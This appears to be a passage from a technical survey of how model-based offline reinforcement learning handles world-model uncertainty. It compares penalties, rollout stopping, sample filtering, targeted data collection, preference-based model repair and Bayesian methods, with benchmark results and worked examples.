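With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. An error of α = 0.01 allows an overestimate of 198, which is nearly the whole range, while α = 0.0001 allows about 2. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the model is very accurate in the known region.

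Caution can also reduce return, and the possible loss depends on when the best policy would enter an unknown region. If it would first do so at step T, the corresponding term in the bound on lost return is 2 r_max γ^T / (1 − γ). In the same example, this term is 181 for T = 10 but only 1.3 for T = 500, so missing data matter far more near the start of a task than near the end.

Training without the HALT safeguard first reached results comparable to earlier offline methods, then often deteriorated after a few hundred policy updates. With HALT, learning was steadier, and the predicted return never rose far above the real one. In 2020 results on twelve D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO averaged 36.6. MOReL did better on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets, and MOPO did better on all four HalfCheetah datasets. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit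 Conservatism* later listed an average of 70.3 for MOPO. The higher score probably comes from better tuning and newer recordings, so the 2020 gap is weak evidence that stopping is better than penalising.

Zidan and colleagues describe stopping as more aggressive than penalising. Yu and colleagues note that a penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Suppose a doorway involves one doubtful step with u = 0.1 and leads to a reward of 1. With λ = 2, the penalty is only 0.2, so the policy can still benefit from going through. With a HALT threshold below 0.1, the rollout stops at that step and never reaches the reward.

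### Stopping while the model is still learning

Stopping rules can also apply to the training of the world model itself. Some models learn by predicting many steps ahead from their own output, which wastes computation early on, when the later predictions are mostly wrong. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, stopped these training rollouts once uncertainty passed a threshold. They based the threshold on the uncertainty two steps ahead, measured at the end of a warm-up phase.

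They compared two scores on a simulated ANYmal robot: the disagreement among five prediction heads on a shared network, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures the spread over ten repeated predictions. With the five heads, training matched the accuracy of fixed 32-step rollouts while using about 72% fewer rollout steps. Its final error over 160 steps was also lower (0.389 against 0.429). With dropout, the rule worked as intended only at a dropout rate of 80%. At rates of 10% and 40%, rollouts stayed at the minimum of four steps.

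In a control experiment, Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths from the adaptive runs and replayed them as a fixed schedule, with no uncertainty score. The resulting models were equally accurate. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them later, and disagreement was a convenient way to find a good schedule. The accuracy of the adaptive runs doesn't show that the score picked out individual bad predictions.

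They also trained policies in the finished model with different penalties. A larger penalty λ narrowed the gap between predicted and simulated returns but lowered the predicted task reward. A narrow gap is a poor target for tuning because a policy that does very little can also have one. The adaptive model gave no clear advantage in policy training over one trained with fixed rollouts.

### Leaving samples out

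Discarding a doubtful sample gives the policy no reason to avoid the region it came from. A penalty or a HALT state would give that region a low value, but discarding the sample adds no artificial penalty and leaves the value there untrained.

In the corridor, a cut-off of 0.06 on the spread keeps the correct steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 but removes every step that starts at 7. The value at 7 is then never trained, so 7 becomes an edge-of-reach state. As in the earlier example, an untrained value of 0.8 would be enough to send the policy towards the wall, even though every remaining sample is correct. The policy would go left if the untrained value happened to be 0.

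Truncating a rollout has the same weakness if the algorithm then uses a value estimate for the last state. MOReL avoids this by ending the rollout in a state with a known, low value. CABI's filter keeps the best 20% of samples, but its main test also used a learning method that stays close to recorded actions. Discarding samples is safest when combined with such a method or with a pessimistic value estimate.

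An agent that can interact with the real environment can also collect the data its world model lacks. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the disagreement among small predictors both to remove unreliable imagined rollouts from policy training and to reward the agent for exploring the regions those rollouts came from. The agent then collects real data where the filter has removed imagined data. Liu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on driving, robot control, Atari games and memory tasks. Offline learning can't use this combination, because filling the gaps requires exploration.

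### Reducing the reward of doubtful successes

A softer filter keeps every sample but gives some less weight. *HaWMPO* does this for robot policies trained in a video model. Its detector gives each eight-frame chunk a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and training uses the reward

R̂ = (1 − αH) R

where R is the reward model's estimate of success and α sets the strength. On three LIBERO task suites, the average success rate was 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the same pipeline without the detector. The gain was uneven, with 8.0 points on one suite, 2.6 on another and a loss of 2.4 on the third.

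These results used α = 0.3. On the suite that got worse, raising α to 1 increased success from 61.6% to 66.2%, compared with 64.0% without a detector. As with λ, the researchers found the better setting by testing policies in the simulator. On a real G1 robot, the method succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at one task and 15 of 20 at another, compared with 16 and 13 for the baseline. These differences are too small to establish an improvement.

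The formula works poorly when successes are rare. Suppose seven of eight rollouts fail with a reward of 0, and the eighth is a hallucinated success with H = 0.9. With α = 0.3, its reward falls from 1 to 0.73. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the reduction. The false success gets an advantage of 2.47 with or without the penalty, so the update reinforces it equally. The score affects the update when a group contains several successes, because the more reliable ones then rank higher. Excluding the false success would avoid this mistake, since the other seven rewards would be equal and give the policy nothing to learn from.

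### Collecting data where the score is high

Penalties and filters leave the model's errors in place. If the agent can act in the real environment, it can use the score to find where new data would be most useful. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) trains an exploration policy whose reward is the variance across the ensemble members' mean predictions. Once the new data enter the training set, the members' predictions converge and the reward there falls, so the agent moves on. Because the score compares mean predictions, ordinary noise should stop attracting the agent once the members have learned it.

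In the corridor, such an agent would go right, because disagreement is larger there, and it would record the wall on its third step. A trial used to tune λ would reach the same place. Retraining the model on that transition makes sense because it also corrects the prediction for later tasks, while a tuned λ only fits the current one.

Running a policy that exploits the model is another way to find useful data, as in the repair of the G1 robot's jumping box. Such a policy finds false, high-reward predictions on which the models agree, which a disagreement score would miss. Hansen and Wang's experiment with self-chosen data also supports targeted collection, though it took place in a simulator, where bad actions do no damage.

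### Repairing a model from human judgments

People can often recognise an impossible event without being able to demonstrate the correct one. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use such judgments to correct a world model. The labeller sees two predicted transitions and chooses the more realistic one. If ℓ(x) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to transition x, training assumes that

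Pr(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(y) − ℓ(x)))

and adjusts the model until realistic transitions become more likely. The formula is the standard one for learning rewards from human preferences, with the reward replaced by the model's own log-probability.

A labeller's choice can depend on how the question is worded. Someone asked which of two maze runs is better might choose the one that passes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, which would reinforce the exploit. The same person would reject that run if asked which is more realistic.

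RENEW uses its labels on states where the members of an ensemble disagree. Its maze experiments started from models trained on 500 transitions per member and used 1,600 labels.

| Maze size | Correct transitions before repair | After repair, random queries | After repair, RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
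| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In the block-pushing game Sokoban, 100,000 labels on randomly chosen states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while targeted labels reduced it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that labelling random states overwrites predictions that were already correct.

A program with access to the true transitions supplied every label, so the experiments don't measure human error or disagreement. Each label also carries little information. A model learned from scratch needed about a million labels to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 ordinary transitions. The method is therefore more promising for repairing a model than for replacing recorded data. The experiments don't test whether policies trained in the repaired models perform better.

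In the corridor, the labeller also has to know about the wall, which can't be learned from the recordings, and the choices have to include something close to the truth. If the three members propose 7.91, 8.00 and 8.09 as the result of a step from 7, the labeller's best choice is 7.91, which is still on the wrong side of the wall. Repeated rounds could move the prediction towards 7, but one real step would give the answer directly.

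### The case against caution

All penalties and stopping rules treat an unknown outcome as a bad one. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* argues that this is often wrong. Its Bayesian alternative keeps many models that fit the recordings, treats each as a possible version of the real environment, and trains a policy to do well on average across them. The policy has a memory, so it can identify after deployment which version it is in.

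The paper's simplest example is a choice between two slot machines, played 100 times. The recordings contain only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A policy with a strong uncertainty penalty always plays the first one. The Bayesian policy tries the second briefly and keeps playing it if it pays more. Trying the second machine loses a little if it turns out to be worse, but gains a lot if it is better.

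The same reasoning applies to the corridor. Suppose the probability of a wall is q. An agent with a memory could try the right side, and turn back if its third step failed to move it. It would then reach position 2 on the eighth step and earn 0.9⁷ × 0.5 = 0.239. Trying the right side is better on average than going straight left if

(1 − q) × 0.729 + q × 0.239 > 0.405

which holds for any q below 0.66. So even if a wall is somewhat more likely than not, caution costs more than it saves. But if hitting the wall broke the robot, at a cost of 1 and with no further reward, the limit would fall to 0.21.

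It is hard to know q. Averaging over models protects a policy only against possibilities that at least one of them represents. None of the three members in the illustration contains a wall, so averaging over them amounts to assuming q = 0. A policy trained in those models would never experience a failed step during training, and its memory would be of little use when one occurred.

The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, relies on long rollouts instead of a penalty to limit overestimated values. It has 100 models instead of the usual five or so, and uses a single one for each entire rollout. It still stops a rollout when the models disagree strongly, but it doesn't treat the end of the rollout as a bad outcome.

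NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on twelve D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running, close to the best cautious method's 83.6. It did worse on mazes, scoring 28.8 against 64.9 for the best other model-based method. Across all 33 datasets tested, its results depended strongly on the recorded data.

| Recordings | Number of datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
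| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This pattern fits the slot-machine example. When the recorded behaviour is poor, staying close to it has little value, and trying something else risks less. The models have too little data to represent the alternatives well when the recordings cover only a narrow range of behaviour.

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY tested the claim more directly. On D4RL walking and running tasks, small penalties made almost no difference to the average score (79.8 and 80.4), while the two largest lowered it to 73.1 and 57.4. On four maze datasets, even the smallest penalty reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0. The comparison favours the version without a penalty, because the other settings had been tuned for that version. Penalties helped on some datasets, such as Hopper's medium recordings, where a suitable penalty raised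 the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

NEUBAY also has the tuning problem, because its researchers chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment. They recommend bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

A method can give bad possibilities extra weight without planning only for the worst. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, draw N models from a larger pool and keep the k that predict the lowest values q_i for the next state. Each kept model gets a weight proportional to exp(−q_i/τ), so a small τ puts nearly all the weight on the model with the lowest value.

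Suppose the right-hand plan is worth 0.729 in two of three corridor models, which have no wall, and 0 in the third, which has one. A policy that uses the plain average, 0.486, goes right, while one that uses the worst case, 0, goes left. With all three models kept, the weighted value is 0.23 at τ = 0.5, which favours left, and 0.42 at τ = 2, which favours right. Lin and colleagues report strong results on D4RL with fixed settings, which reduces the need for tuning on those tasks, but in a new environment someone still has to choose how much weight to give the bad possibilities.

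### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how well the recordings cover the task, how serious a failure would be and whether the agent can run new trials. The table gives starting points, which are judgments based on the evidence so far. No experiment has compared all of them under the same conditions.

| Data coverage | Cost of failure | New trials | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
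|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Low | Yes | Collect data where the score is high or a policy exploits the model, then retrain | Errors that neither search reaches |
| Any | High | A few, supervised | Start with a strong penalty and relax it between trials | Relaxing it too far in one step |
| Moderate, or poor recorded behaviour | Low | None before deployment | Average over many models, with long rollouts and a policy that can adapt | An error that all the models share |
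| Narrow, competent behaviour | Low | No | Penalise doubtful steps, or stop in a low-value state | Missing a better route outside the data |
| Narrow | High | No | Keep the existing controller or stay close to recorded actions | Little or no improvement |
| Gaps where people can recognise impossible events | Any | No | Repair the model from judgments of realism, then choose from the rows above | Labelling mistakes, and errors that look realistic |
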